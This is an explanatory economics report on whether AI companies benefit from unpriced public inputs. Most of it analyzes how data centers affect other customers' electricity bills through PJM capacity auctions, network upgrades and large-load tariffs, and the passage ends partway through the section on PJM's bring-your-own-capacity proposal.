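# Unpriced Public Inputs to AI: Measuring the Hidden Subsidy and Choosing Charges for It

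## How to tell whether an input is subsidized

Companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI) services buy most of what they need, but they pay little or nothing for some resources, including text written by the public, spare capacity on the electric grid, clean air, and the time of people who check what AI systems produce. Critics call these resources a hidden subsidy. Defenders answer that a free good doesn't become a subsidy just because someone profits from using it. Economists have tools for settling such disputes, and the answer differs from one resource to the next.

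Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot to explain a clause in a lease. The chatbot's company pays for chips, a data center, electricity, and engineers. It may pay less than the full cost of several other inputs. People who never dealt with the company wrote much of the text the model learned law and English from. The data center takes up capacity on power lines that other customers also need. Its cooling system may evaporate drinking water, and the power plants that supply it may put soot and carbon dioxide into the air. If the tenant posts the answer on a housing forum, a volunteer moderator may have to check whether it is right.

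Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, go through a longer list of this sort and conclude that AI firms keep large private gains while other people bear much of the cost. A strict definition helps in checking such a claim. An unpriced input is a resource used in making or running AI for which the user pays less than the cost its use imposes on others. A free input doesn't qualify if its use imposes no cost on anyone, because zero is then the right price.

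### The terms

An external cost is a cost that falls on people who are not party to the transaction and whom nobody compensates. A family downwind of a power plant breathes the soot from a data center's electricity and gets no check in the mail. (The tenant who spends ten minutes double-checking the chatbot is a party to the transaction, so those ten minutes are a cost of using AI but not an external one. Faivre and Cen count users' checking time together with everyone else's, which blurs the line.)

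A price effect on others is the loss to other buyers when new demand raises the market price. For example, when a data center bids for power on a hot afternoon, the wholesale price rises and a household pays more for the same kilowatt-hour. Power plant owners gain what the household loses, so this is a transfer to sellers and not in itself a waste of resources. Economists call it a pecuniary externality, an unfortunate name because it suggests that a higher bill is the same kind of problem as pollution.

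Incremental cost is the cost that would disappear if a given customer or use disappeared. Kury (2026), in *It may be almost impossible to make data centers pay*, gives the example of a data center built 50 yards from a substation. The 50 yards of power line that connect it are clearly an incremental cost, because no one would build the line without the data center. The case is harder when the substation itself needs an upgrade to serve the data center. Kury expects regulators to spread that cost over all customers, because everyone uses the grid. But if the upgrade would not have happened without the data center, it is also part of the data center's incremental cost.

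A cross-subsidy occurs when a customer pays less than its incremental cost and other customers make up the difference. Jamison (2006), in *Cost Concepts for Utility Regulators*, imagines a firm that makes products A and B for $1 million in total. Making A alone would cost $750,000, so the incremental cost of B is $250,000. If B's buyers pay only $200,000, A's buyers must pay $800,000, which is more than they would pay if the firm made only A. If B's buyers pay $260,000, there is no cross-subsidy, though A's buyers may still feel that B's buyers should pay more of the shared overheads. Jamison explicitly states that a subsidy-free price and a fair price can differ.

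Something is nonrival if one person can use it without leaving less for others. A forum post on tenancy law is nonrival because reading it doesn't use it up. But a crawler (a program that copies web pages in bulk) also uses the forum's server time, which is rival, so it can slow the site for everyone else.

### Pigou's charge and Coase's reply

In *The Economics of Welfare*, the English economist Arthur Pigou explained why markets handle external costs badly. A business keeps investing as long as the next pound pays off, counting only its own returns. When its investment also affects other people, it may therefore invest too much or too little for society as a whole. Factory smoke, for example, damaged buildings and vegetables and added to a whole town's laundry, but the factory owner had no reason to count these costs.

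Pigou proposed taxing activities that do uncharged harm and subsidizing those that bring unpaid benefits. Such a tax is called a corrective charge, or Pigouvian tax, when it equals the external cost of one more unit of the activity. Suppose one more megawatt-hour does $20 of damage to other people's lungs. With a $20 charge, a data center buys that megawatt-hour only if it is worth at least the market price plus $20. The charge would stop only computing worth less than that, and plenty would continue. Pigou saw a rough version of this in Britain's petrol duty and motor-car tax, which paid for the roads that cars wore out.

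The half of Pigou's argument that concerns bounties gets less attention, but it may matter more for public text. Pigou borrowed the example of a lighthouse, which guides many ships that no one can easily charge, and ranked scientific research first among activities that benefit people who never paid for them. Someone who answers strangers' questions about leases is in much the same position as the lighthouse keeper. Pigou's reasoning supports paying that person, but it doesn't follow that every reader should be charged.

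Coase (1960) argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* that economists had drawn the wrong lesson from Pigou. Preventing harm to one party harms the other. If a confectioner's machinery disturbs the doctor next door, silencing it harms the confectioner, so the two harms must be compared. The neighbors may also be able to reach an agreement without a tax.

Coase's example is a rancher whose cattle stray onto a farmer's land. A third steer would destroy another $3 of crops a year. If the rancher is liable, keeping that steer costs $3 in damages. If the rancher is not liable, the farmer will offer up to $3 to have the steer removed, and keeping it means giving up that money. Either way the steer costs the rancher $3, so the rancher keeps it only if it brings in more. The herd is therefore the same size under either rule, and only who pays whom changes.

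This result weakens the inference that a company is subsidized merely because it pays nothing. But the result holds only if the law has settled who has which right and bargaining costs little. Coase called the assumption of costless bargaining very unrealistic, since people have to find one another, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side is keeping to it. He granted that government regulation might do better than the market when smoke reaches a vast number of people, but warned that regulation has costs too and that doing nothing will often cost less than either.

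AI's inputs fall at very different points on this scale. A utility and a data-center developer are only two parties, both with lawyers, so they can write a contract for a power line. A large publisher can license its archive. The ten thousand people who wrote a housing forum can't each negotiate with an AI company, and they don't know what rights they'd be selling, because courts are still working those out. Faivre and Cen cite one American case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which the court held that training on copyrighted books was fair use, and another in which artists allege that an AI company copied their work without permission. No one is going to negotiate with every person who breathes soot downwind of a power plant.

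### A test in five questions

An analyst can turn all this into a test for any particular input:

1. Who bears the cost?
2. Is it a real use of resources or a transfer?
3. Does use by one leave less for others?
4. Does the price of one more unit equal its cost to society?
5. Does the human alternative use the same free input?

It is hard to tell who bears the cost of a data center's electricity. It may be other customers, the utility's shareholders, taxpayers, the data center itself, or nobody. EPRI's *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, a brief from a power-industry research institute, reports that data centers modestly lowered US retail rates between 2015 and 2024, and suggests this is because new demand spreads the grid's fixed costs over more kilowatt-hours. *Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026) finds that data centers have already raised wholesale prices, but describes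 the effect on the whole bill as ambiguous in theory, because fixed costs per customer can fall while energy costs rise.

Checking customers one at a time can also miss a cross-subsidy. Jamison describes a water company that serves four neighborhoods at a total cost of $3,160. Leaving out any one of them would save $680, so a neighborhood that pays $700 appears to cover its cost. Leaving out two adjacent ones would save $1,550, because the company would also no longer need a stretch of pipe. If those two pay $700 each, together they pay $150 less than the cost of serving them both. The other two neighborhoods then pay $1,760 for water they could have supplied to themselves for $1,610.

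Data centers clustered in one county could each cover their own incremental cost and still, together, fail to pay for a transmission line that none would have needed alone. To catch such shortfalls, the Illinois General Assembly's *Subsidy Tests* apply the incremental-cost rule to groups of services as well as to single ones. In *Cross-Subsidy Analysis with More Than Two Services*, Faulhaber (2005) reviewed thirty years of these tests, which grew out of an earlier Faulhaber article, and found that people had often misunderstood and misapplied them.

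An expense is a real cost, rather than a transfer, if it reflects something that was used up, such as fuel, copper, water or people's time. Household bills usually mix the two. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (2026), a modeling study of Texas, attributes 68% of the projected rise in household costs to wholesale prices and 32% to transmission charges. The transmission charges pay for building wires, which is a real cost, while the wholesale part is, at least in the short run, largely a transfer from households to power plant owners.

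Whether one user leaves less for others can depend on the hour. A data center can draw power at three in the morning without taking any from others because the line has room to spare, but on the hottest afternoon of the year the same megawatt displaces someone else's or requires the grid to run its most expensive plant. "Spare capacity" is therefore free only some of the time, and a yearly average hides the hours when it isn't.

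The price of one more unit can also leave out part of what that unit costs society. Faivre and Cen note that utilities generally price water to recover the cost of pipes and pumps, so in a dry region the price of another gallon leaves out the water's value to the next user. Electricity prices leave out most of the damage from emissions. In *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy*, Muller (2026) estimates that in six of the ten states with the most data-center pollution damage, the damage per megawatt-hour exceeds the average commercial price of the power. Muller uses each region's average emissions, but the plant that supplies one more megawatt-hour may be cleaner or dirtier than average.

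An input can be cross-subsidized even when its price equals its marginal cost. For example, a data center may pay the full fuel cost of every kilowatt-hour it uses but nothing toward the substation that the utility enlarged for it.

People skip the comparison with human work more often than any other step. If the tenant doesn't ask the chatbot, they may ask a paralegal, who also learned from free public text, also works in an air-conditioned office, and perhaps drives there. A burden that both routes place equally on the public can't explain why one is cheaper. The relevant measure is the difference in burden per task, which may be small for reading old text and large for, say, the load that crawlers put on a volunteer-run server.

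### Where the test can mislead

Zero can be the right price for a nonrival good, so a zero price alone doesn't show that an input is subsidized. Charging for each use of an existing forum post would turn away some users who would have harmed nobody, and society would lose the benefit of those uses without saving anything. The harm arises with new posts. If people stop answering questions because their readers have gone to the chatbot, the supply of new text shrinks, which Faivre and Cen raise as weaker incentives for human creation. A policymaker can therefore consistently want free access to old text and payment for new text, but can't tell from a single number for "the value of the data" which of the two needs fixing.

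Large losses to competitors can make an input look subsidized when it is not. Pigou rejected the fallacy, already popular in the era of gas lamps, that a new technology should compensate the businesses it undercuts. By that logic, railways would have owed compensation to canals. He argued that when the price falls, buyers gain what the old producers lose, so there is no net loss to charge for.

The same goes for a translator whose fees drop because of AI. Clients save what the translator loses, so the lost fees are a transfer, not an external cost, though any months the translator spends out of work are a real loss of labor. Faivre and Cen agree that replacing workers is not in itself an externality; they see the problem in wider effects such as strain on public budgets. A transfer can still be unfair. Faivre and Cen also defend taxes as a way to redistribute AI's gains, and that case can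 hold even where no resources are wasted, but it needs a different argument from Pigou's.

Discounts need the same care. Harvard Magazine's *How AI Could Be Raising Your Energy Bill* (2025) describes a lawsuit over Duke Energy, a utility in the Carolinas that had offered cheap power to one of its largest customers and planned to shift the $325 million cost to customers who couldn't leave. That is a cost shift, but it was a cross-subsidy in the strict sense only if the discounted price fell below the incremental cost of serving the large customer. If it didn't, the other customers might have lost even more if the large customer had left.

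Tax breaks differ from unpriced inputs because they are open subsidies. When a state exempts data centers from sales tax, legislators vote for the exemption, taxpayers fund it, and officials can add up the lost revenue. No one votes for an unpriced input or records it in a budget, and its cost may fall on a neighbor who has never heard of the data center. A legislature can repeal a tax break, but correcting an unpriced input requires a new price or rule. Tax breaks can also make unpaid costs larger. Gargano and Giacoletti, cited by Kay and colleagues, found that state incentives shift where companies build data centers, without a matching rise in local tech jobs. If an exemption draws a data center to a strained grid or a dry valley, the unpaid costs there grow. The tax break is still a separate sum, and adding it to the unpaid costs of water or air would obscure the size of each.

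### The adjusted cost advantage

All of this matters for the question of how much of AI's cheapness is real. For a given task, done to the same standard either way:

**Adjusted cost advantage = human cost − AI's private cost − AI's unpaid costs + the human alternative's unpaid costs**

The human cost is what the buyer spends to have a person do the job. AI's private cost is what the seller and buyer together spend to have AI do it, including the buyer's time checking the output. It should reflect the seller's costs rather than the seller's price, because a company that sells below cost is using its investors' money, which is a private subsidy rather than a public one. The unpaid terms should include only real resource costs, so they exclude price effects on others and tax breaks. An analyst who wants to know how much of AI's advantage depends on tax breaks can add them back to AI's private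 cost as a separate step.

Whether unpaid costs change the comparison depends on how large they are relative to AI's apparent saving, as some invented numbers show. If a paralegal charges $40 to explain the lease clause and AI costs $1, AI saves $39. Adding unpaid costs of $2 for AI and 50 cents for the paralegal reduces the saving to $37.50, so AI is still much cheaper. For a routine job such as sorting a batch of emails, where the human cost is $3 and AI's private cost is $2, the same unpaid costs turn an apparent saving of $1 into a loss of 50 cents.

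The most common error in this sum is double counting. Muller's damage figures, for instance, don't subtract what power plants already pay for tradable pollution permits. Those payments reach the data center through its electricity bill, so they are already part of AI's private cost, and an analyst has to subtract them from the unpaid term. A new corrective charge also moves an amount from AI's unpaid costs to its private cost, so the adjusted advantage on that task stays the same. But the charge reduces the saving that the buyer sees, which can change the choice between the chatbot and the paralegal.

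## Estimating what data centers add to other people's electricity bills

An electricity bill pays for the energy a customer uses, for power plants to stand ready when demand is high, and for wires. A new data center can raise other people's bills by three main routes. It can push up the price of capacity, which is what plants earn for standing ready. It can lead a utility to enlarge lines and substations that everyone pays for. Or it can fail to open after somebody has built or reserved a plant to serve it. (It can also raise the hourly price of energy, which was the larger effect in the Texas study.)

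### How the costs reach other customers

In a capacity market, a grid operator forecasts the highest demand in a future year, adds a reserve, and holds an auction to pay plants to be available that year. It accepts the cheapest offers until it has enough, and the last offer it accepts sets the price for all of them. Extra demand from data centers therefore raises the price of every megawatt, including the ones households need.

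The capacity price has risen more than tenfold on the grid that PJM Interconnection runs for 67 million people in all or parts of 13 states and the District of Columbia. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report from New Jersey's utility regulator, gives the price as $28.92 per megawatt per day for the year that began in June 2024 and $269.92 for the year after. The latest auction, for the year beginning in June 2028, cleared at $325. One energy company's strategist told customers that the monthly capacity charge for a factory that draws 10 megawatts will probably rise from about $6,000 in 2024 to $70,000 in 2028, according to Utility Dive, a trade publication.

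Network upgrades are harder to trace, because a utility can class a bigger line far from the data center as a reliability upgrade that benefits everybody. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Simon Guevara, 2026), a research survey for Columbia University, cites an estimate that utilities charged customers in seven of PJM's states $4.3 billion in 2024 for transmission projects needed to connect data centers. Utilities have a reason to build generously, since they earn a regulated return on what they invest. They normally recover the cost of a line over decades, so an analyst can't add a construction total to one year's capacity charges.

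Some of those lines may turn out to be unnecessary. Utility Dive reported that PJM based an $11.6 billion transmission plan on a data center demand forecast that it later trimmed. Pennsylvania's ratepayer advocate, an official who represents customers, asked PJM to reject a $1.7 billion line in the plan, partly because the demand was so uncertain.

Predicting which data centers will open is hard because a developer can ask several utilities for power and build in only one place. A former Google director estimated, according to RTO Insider, that there could be five to ten times more requests than data centers being built. If a utility builds a plant for a data center that never opens, households may still be paying for it forty years later. Buying too much capacity in an auction is a smaller mistake because the purchase lasts one year.

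PJM's record of forecasting data center demand is mixed. In July 2025, large loads, which are mostly data centers, peaked at about 8,170 megawatts in the zones that PJM (2026) reports, slightly above the short-range forecast of about 7,740. But the capacity auction normally relies on forecasts made three years ahead, and those have been coming down. Power Magazine reported that in January 2026 PJM cut its forecast of peak demand for summer 2028 by 4,414 megawatts, or 2.6%, partly because it had started vetting data center requests more strictly.

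In November, after PJM had held the auction for 2028, utilities lowered their forecasts for large customers. Howland (2026), in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*, cited analysts who thought PJM might now need only 630 megawatts from a special purchase it had planned at 6,800 megawatts. About two weeks later, consumer advocates and PJM's market monitor asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it had taken data centers out of the forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut*).

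### When a new customer lowers the rate

A data center also helps to pay for the grid that already exists, and this can outweigh the costs it brings. Imagine a utility with fixed costs of $1,000 million a year and sales of 10 terawatt-hours (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours). Fixed costs then come to 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data center adds 2 terawatt-hours of sales, and everyone pays the same rate. What happens to that rate depends on how much new fixed cost the data center causes:

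| New fixed cost per year | Rate for everyone | Data center pays | Change for other customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150 million | 9.6 cents | $192 million | $42 million less |
| $200 million | 10.0 cents | $200 million | none |
| $400 million | 11.7 cents | $233 million | $167 million more |

The break-even added cost is $200 million because the data center would pay that much at the old rate. If it adds $150 million in costs, it covers all of them and contributes $42 million to the old costs. If it adds $400 million, it pays $233 million and the other customers pay the remaining $167 million, which is a cross-subsidy in the strict sense.

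EPRI's *Win-Win Watts* (2026) gives the general rule that new demand lowers average prices if the long-run incremental cost of serving it is below the system's average cost, and raises them if it is above. EPRI says the comparison should be with future average cost, because utilities have to replace old plants whether or not data centers come, and a big new customer can share that expense.

Data centers' steady demand can also help hold down other people's bills. Average demand on the US system is about 55% of peak demand, while for data centers the figure is often 70–90%, so a data center buys more kilowatt-hours for each megawatt of capacity it needs. But this advantage may vanish where the grid has no spare capacity, because a data center that runs around the clock also draws power when demand peaks, such as on the hottest afternoon of the year.

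The example assumes that the old $1,000 million stays the same. That is reasonable for a utility that owns its plants, since a new customer doesn't change what the utility already spent on them. In a capacity market, though, old plants also earn the new price, so the cost of the existing system can rise even if nobody builds anything. Spreading that cost over more customers may not offset the increase.

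### Rerunning PJM's auctions

Monitoring Analytics, the independent firm that monitors PJM's markets, measures this effect by calculating what each auction would have cost with existing and forecast data centers removed from the demand forecast, then comparing the result with the actual charges. Its *Market Monitor Report* (2026), published in July, attributes $6.3 billion of the latest auction's $16.4 billion to data centers, or 38%. For the last four auctions together, the figure is $29.4 billion, or 46% of the $63.6 billion total reported by Utility Dive.

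People have misreported these figures. According to the headline of *Watchdog* (2026), an article on an Ohio manufacturers' website, forecasts of unbuilt data centers are costing customers $47 billion over three years. That is roughly the total of *all* capacity charges in the first three of those auctions. The monitor's estimate for data centers in the same auctions was $23.1 billion, including data centers already running (Utility Dive, 2026).

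The $29.4 billion also doesn't isolate the effect of the AI boom. To calculate it, the monitor removes every data center, including those that store company records or stream films. About 5,000 of the 21,470 megawatts in the forecast for the latest auction were already included in PJM's ordinary load forecast.

Data centers also pay part of the $29.4 billion themselves. At $325 per megawatt per day, 21,470 megawatts cost about $2.5 billion a year, which leaves roughly $3.8 billion of the $6.3 billion for everyone else. The same arithmetic for all four auctions gives about $7 billion paid by data centers and $22 billion paid by other customers. (This is rough. It treats a megawatt of demand as a megawatt of purchased capacity, and it assumes that every forecast data center opens. If some don't, other customers pay their share as well.)

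The monitor has also estimated data centers' share of the total cost of wholesale power. In the first half of 2026, wholesale power in PJM cost $114.50 per megawatt-hour, and it would have cost $103.40 without data centers' effect on capacity charges. The difference, about $11, is 9.7% of the total. A household that uses 10 megawatt-hours a year would pay about $110 more a year if its supplier passed on the full amount. With July included, the share was 9%, according to Utility Dive (2026).

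These percentages cover only the capacity market. Joseph Bowring, the president of Monitoring Analytics, says data centers have raised energy and transmission costs too, so the full effect is probably larger. But data centers aren't responsible for every increase. Energy costs rose by about $23 per megawatt-hour between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, but they also fell from $155 in January 2026 to $40 in March while data centers kept running.

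Each rerun of the auction changes only one thing, so it is easy to read too much into the result. The auction for 2025/26 cost about $14.7 billion, and the monitor attributed $9.3 billion of that to data centers. It also attributed about $4.4 billion to a new PJM method for rating how dependable each plant is, as Utility Dive reported. Monitoring Analytics (2024) attributed $5.1 billion to plants that PJM excused from offering or left out of the supply. These estimates total $18.8 billion, more than the auction cost. They can all be correct, because removing any one cause lowers the price a lot when supply is tight, so the estimates count much of the same increase more than once.

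Other analysts explain the price increase differently. Beer, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates*, attribute about half of the increase from the 2024/25 auction to the 2025/26 auction to growth in demand, mostly from data centers, and the rest to changes in market rules, plant retirements and other causes. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of Cold Air*, mainly blame PJM's auction design. They rebuilt PJM's reliability model and estimate that errors in the original cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Both these errors and data centers can raise the price, since buying too much capacity costs customers most when supply is short.

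PJM capped prices in the last three auctions, which probably reduced the measured effect of data centers. The monitor estimated that the cap saved customers $13.1 billion in the first two of those auctions, Utility Dive reported. On the other hand, the $16.4 billion is the auction price multiplied by all the capacity that cleared. PJM has warned, according to Power Magazine, that this isn't the total cost to customers, because utilities that own plants or have contracts with them don't pay the auction price for that capacity.

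### How much of the money is a transfer

In a hypothetical capacity auction, households and businesses need 100 units, and the price is $150 a unit. Data centers then add demand for 10 more units, and the grid operator has to accept offers of up to $300 a unit to meet it. The operator now pays $300 for each of the 110 units, so total charges rise from $15,000 to $33,000.

Data centers pay $3,000 of this. Owners spend between $150 and $300 to provide each of the ten extra units, perhaps $2,250 in all, so the data centers more than cover the cost of the capacity they use. But the other customers now pay $30,000 for capacity that used to cost them $15,000. The extra $15,000 goes to the owners of plants that would have been there anyway. By the definitions above, it is a price effect on others, not a cross-subsidy or an external cost.

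In a market that works well, a transfer like this doesn't last. Companies respond to high prices by building plants, and the new supply brings the price back down toward the cost of building. Very little of this has happened in PJM. The latest auction cleared only about 525 megawatts of new or upgraded capacity, according to Power Magazine, against a forecast that included 21,470 megawatts of data center demand. Between the two previous auctions, both of which cleared at record prices, the supply offered grew by just 956 megawatts, to about 136,000, according to PJM.

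Lahvis and colleagues give several reasons. Developers struggle to get permits and sites, and worldwide demand for power plant equipment has made it scarce and expensive. The auction also guarantees a price for only one year, which does little to reassure investors in a plant that must earn money for decades. Developers also don't know how many data centers will be built or what rules PJM will apply in future auctions.

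Slow entry of new supply prolongs the transfer and also makes blackouts more likely for everyone, because it leaves a smaller reserve. For 2027/28, PJM secured a reserve of 14.4% above expected peak demand, against a target of 20%. PJM blames the shortfall on data center demand combined with supply chain problems. The monitor's $29.4 billion doesn't include the added blackout risk.

High prices can help even when nobody builds new plants, because they may keep an old one from closing. A rerun of a past auction can't show which plants would have retired if the price had stayed at $29, so it probably underestimates what the price would have been without data centers.

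Most of the about $22 billion that other customers pay is therefore probably a transfer to plant owners. Households have good reason to object to it, but a corrective charge of that size would be far too high. Under Pigou's rule, the charge should cover only the real costs that data centers impose: extra plants and wires they don't pay for, capacity bought for data centers that never open, and a less reliable grid.

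### Studies that find small or opposite effects

Research on retail prices, the prices households pay, is much more favorable to data centers. *Is AI Trained on Public Money?* (Feher, Garcia-Appendini and Mihet, 2025) combines data from 2010 to 2023 on US data centers' energy use, utility prices, and local businesses' revenue, employment and emissions. It uses outside factors that made some places more attractive to data centers to compare how prices changed where data center demand grew more and where it grew less. A simple before-and-after comparison would have been unreliable because companies may choose places where they expect power to stay cheap.

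They found no detectable effect on local electricity prices or on anything else they measured. They then built a regional model to match that result and used it to test larger increases in demand than any seen through 2023. In the model, such increases could raise household bills noticeably unless regulation or power from elsewhere offset them.

Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory compared states between 2019 and 2024. According to EPRI's summary, they found that a 10% increase in electricity use was associated with a fall of about 0.6 cents per kilowatt-hour in the average price, after inflation. That size is plausible, since 10% more sales with no new fixed cost would lower the rate by 0.9 cents in the hypothetical utility above. But the effect was smaller for households than for customers as a whole, and EPRI warns that the pattern may partly reflect large customers choosing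 to locate where prices were low.

Beer and colleagues, of the consultancy E3, reviewed 11 studies and report no quantitative evidence that other customers have subsidized data centers in the past. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, paid for the review and read it before publication. EPRI gets much of its money from electricity companies, which profit from selling more power. These ties to industry do not make the findings wrong, but some of the evidence in the E3 review comes from E3's own earlier work, including a study for Virginia's legislature, which found no shift of costs to households or small businesses, and a study of Amazon's data centers in four utility areas.

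In the Amazon study, each site paid its utility an average of $3.4 million a year more than it cost to serve. Rivera Rivota and colleagues give that figure for a typical 100-megawatt data center, which would use up to 876,000 megawatt-hours a year. At that maximum, the surplus is only about $4 per megawatt-hour, and a modest error in estimating the cost of service would eliminate it.

The E3 review also cites a comparison in which Texas and Virginia, where demand grew most, had the smallest rate increases, while California and New York, where demand fell, had the largest. This is weak evidence about data centers. Wildfire spending by California's utilities adds roughly 4 cents to each kilowatt-hour, according to Rivera Rivota and colleagues, and the utilities would have had to spend that money with or without data centers. Another study in the review, from Georgia Tech, found that rates rose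 slightly on average in a sample of counties after their first data center arrived.

The Columbia review, which Google's charitable arm supported, reports evidence on both sides. Average retail prices roughly kept pace with inflation from 2019 to 2024. In 2025 residential prices rose more than twice as fast as inflation, and average prices rose in real terms even in Virginia and Texas, where they had been falling. The review attributes price increases to causes that differ by region, including storms, fuel prices, aging equipment and new demand. It also cites an analysis in which wholesale prices near data centers rose by up to 20% compared with places more than 150 miles away.

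### Why both sets of results can be true

Much of the disagreement comes from the periods the studies cover. Feher and colleagues' data stop in 2023, and the Lawrence Berkeley comparison stops in 2024. PJM's capacity price didn't jump to $269.92 until June 2025, so neither study could have included its effect. Before then, many grids had spare capacity, and a new customer mostly helped pay for what was already there.

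The studies also make different comparisons. Feher and colleagues looked at whether more data center growth in a place caused larger price increases there. But an increase in PJM's capacity price can affect a county with no data centers as well as one with fifty, and comparing the two would show no difference. State averages can also hide the effect by mixing PJM with regions that buy power differently. Beer and colleagues note that PJM was the exception to the Lawrence Berkeley pattern.

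A study of cost shifting can miss an increase in household bills. If the price of capacity doubles and every group of customers pays it in proportion to its demand, a regulator who checks whether each group is paying its share will find nothing wrong, even though every household's bill has gone up. The monitor's rerun measures that increase, but it doesn't measure whether a particular data center pays for the substation it needed.

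The same data center could lower bills in a state with idle plants and raise them in one that is short of power. Tight supply is becoming more common. EPRI cites a 2024 projection by the North American grid reliability organization that about half the continent's jurisdictions could have too little reserve by 2029. An estimate of what a new data center will add to its neighbors' bills should start with how much spare capacity the local grid will have when the center opens, and the national average for 2019–2024 is a poor guide to that.

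## Choosing a charge for grid capacity

Regulators and politicians have tried four ways to make data centers pay for the grid capacity they use: special tariffs, rules that push them to bring their own capacity, a public pledge, and a tax on their electricity. Each addresses only some of the routes by which costs reach other customers. For example, a tariff that makes a data center pay for its substation does nothing about the price in the next capacity auction.

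The right charge also depends on its purpose. A corrective charge should cover only real costs, such as extra lines and plants. Protecting households from the higher capacity price, which is mostly a transfer, is also a reasonable aim, but it requires a different kind of rule.

### Large-load tariffs

If a data center closes early or never opens, the utility's unrecovered spending on lines built for it becomes a stranded cost, which other customers often end up paying. The New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's *Large Load Policy & Technical Analysis Survey* (2026) examines how states handle this problem and calls the newest large-load tariffs their most potent tool.

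Most of these tariffs rely on a minimum payment. Suppose a utility builds lines and a substation for a 500-megawatt data center. They cost $40 million a year, which the utility plans to recover by charging $80,000 a year per megawatt. The data center opens but draws only 200 megawatts. With no minimum, it pays $16 million a year and other customers pay the remaining $24 million. If it must pay for at least 85% of the capacity it contracted for, it pays $34 million and other customers pay $6 million.

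AEP Ohio, which delivers power to much of the state, sets its minimum for new data centers at 85% for up to 12 years. Lindemann and Haynes's *U.S. Data Center Gold Rush Drives Surge in New Utility Tariffs* reports that Pennsylvania's utility commission proposed a model tariff in November 2025 with a minimum of 80% and a contract of at least five years. Their database listed 77 tariffs and service rules for large customers on March 31, 2026, from 60 utilities in 36 states. Regulators had approved 51 of them, and 26 were pending. States approved 29 such tariffs in 2025, up from 14 in the previous seven years combined.

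The length of the contract usually matters more than the percentage. The table shows how much of a line's cost a data center would cover if it made its minimum payments but used no power, assuming the utility recovers the cost in equal parts over 40 years.

| Terms | Minimum payment | Years | Share of cost covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania's 2025 proposal | 80% | 5 | 10% |
| AEP Ohio | 85% | 12 | 26% |
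| Maryland's House Bill 900 | 90% | 24 | 51% |

These figures are rough and leave out interest. The Pennsylvania figure also leaves out any extra years in which the data center builds up to full demand, and the AEP Ohio figure assumes the full minimum from the first year. The Maryland bill died in committee, but the New Mexico survey describes its terms in detail because they resemble those of the strictest tariffs states have approved. The bill would have given a data center up to four years to reach full demand, then required a commitment of at least 20 more years.

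A tariff's other terms can make up for a low figure in the last column. Pennsylvania's proposal also requires collateral large enough to cover the network upgrades. Without collateral, a minimum payment may be worth little, because a developer can set up a separate company for each site and let it go bankrupt. Maryland's bill asked for collateral equal to half the contract's total minimum payments, but would have excused companies with strong credit ratings and plenty of cash. It also set an exit fee of ten years' minimum payments for a data center that left after its tenth year.

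A simpler approach is to have the data center pay for the upgrade before the utility builds it, so that no cost is left unrecovered if the data center leaves. The drawback is that the utility may be paid twice for the same equipment. If a factory takes over the line a year after the data center leaves, the utility should pass on the factory's payment for it rather than keep it. Exit fees raise the same problem, so a fair one would fall if the utility found a new customer.

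Under another of Pennsylvania's terms, data centers would pay less if they accepted interruptible service or generated power on site, which makes sense if they need less from the grid at peak times. Under a separate term, they would contribute each year to a fund for customers who can't pay their bills. The amount those customers can't pay doesn't correspond to a data center's peak demand, so this contribution is redistribution rather than a corrective charge.

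Tariffs also differ a lot in what they charge a data center that meets all its commitments. E3's *Comparing Large Load Tariffs for Data Centers Across U.S. Utilities* (2026) calculated the bill for the same hypothetical 25-megawatt data center under five tariffs. The bill ranged from about 6.4 cents per kilowatt-hour under one of Dominion's Virginia tariffs to 9.4 cents at Georgia Power. At full load, the difference is about $6.6 million a year. The Virginia bill is below the average industrial rate at these utilities, which was 8 to 8.5 cents, but it is a cross-subsidy only if it is below the incremental cost of serving that data center.

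Even under a strict tariff, a data center can meet every term of its contract and still raise the price that households across PJM pay for capacity. AEP Ohio and the big Pennsylvania utilities deliver power but don't own the plants that generate it, so their tariffs mainly protect other customers from paying for unused wires. Where a utility owns its plants, a tariff can require minimum payments for those too.

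A tariff may also fail to cover upgrades far from the data center. PJM spreads the cost of many large transmission lines across several utilities, using a formula approved by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale power markets and interstate transmission. FERC ordered changes to how PJM handles large customers in June 2026, but consumer advocates from five states complained that the order didn't address who pays for network upgrades, according to *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* (Howland, 2026).

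Developers can also avoid large-load tariffs by keeping each site below the size threshold. Lindemann and Haynes found that nearly all such tariffs before 2025 applied from 25 megawatts or less, but about two-thirds of those approved in 2025 start between 50 and 150 megawatts. A higher threshold spares ordinary factories the paperwork, but it also gives a developer a reason to build two 45-megawatt data centers instead of one 90-megawatt center. Pennsylvania's proposal partly addresses this by also covering customers whose sites total at least 100 megawatts, though a developer with two 45-megawatt sites would still be exempt.

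### Bring your own capacity or be cut off first

In August 2026, PJM proposed a rule aimed at the capacity price. It would have applied to new customers of 50 megawatts or more that started up after June 1, 2027. They could connect without bringing new capacity, but would then have to cut their demand or switch to backup generators before other customers when power ran short. PJM's *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026) also says PJM would stop buying capacity for them, starting with the auction for 2029/30.

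The hypothetical auction in the previous section shows why this would help. Data centers added 10 units of demand, which doubled the price to $300. If PJM leaves those 10 units out, the price stays at $150 and other customers keep the $15,000 they would have paid to plant owners. If the data centers bring 10 units of new capacity instead, supply rises with demand and the price again stays near $150.

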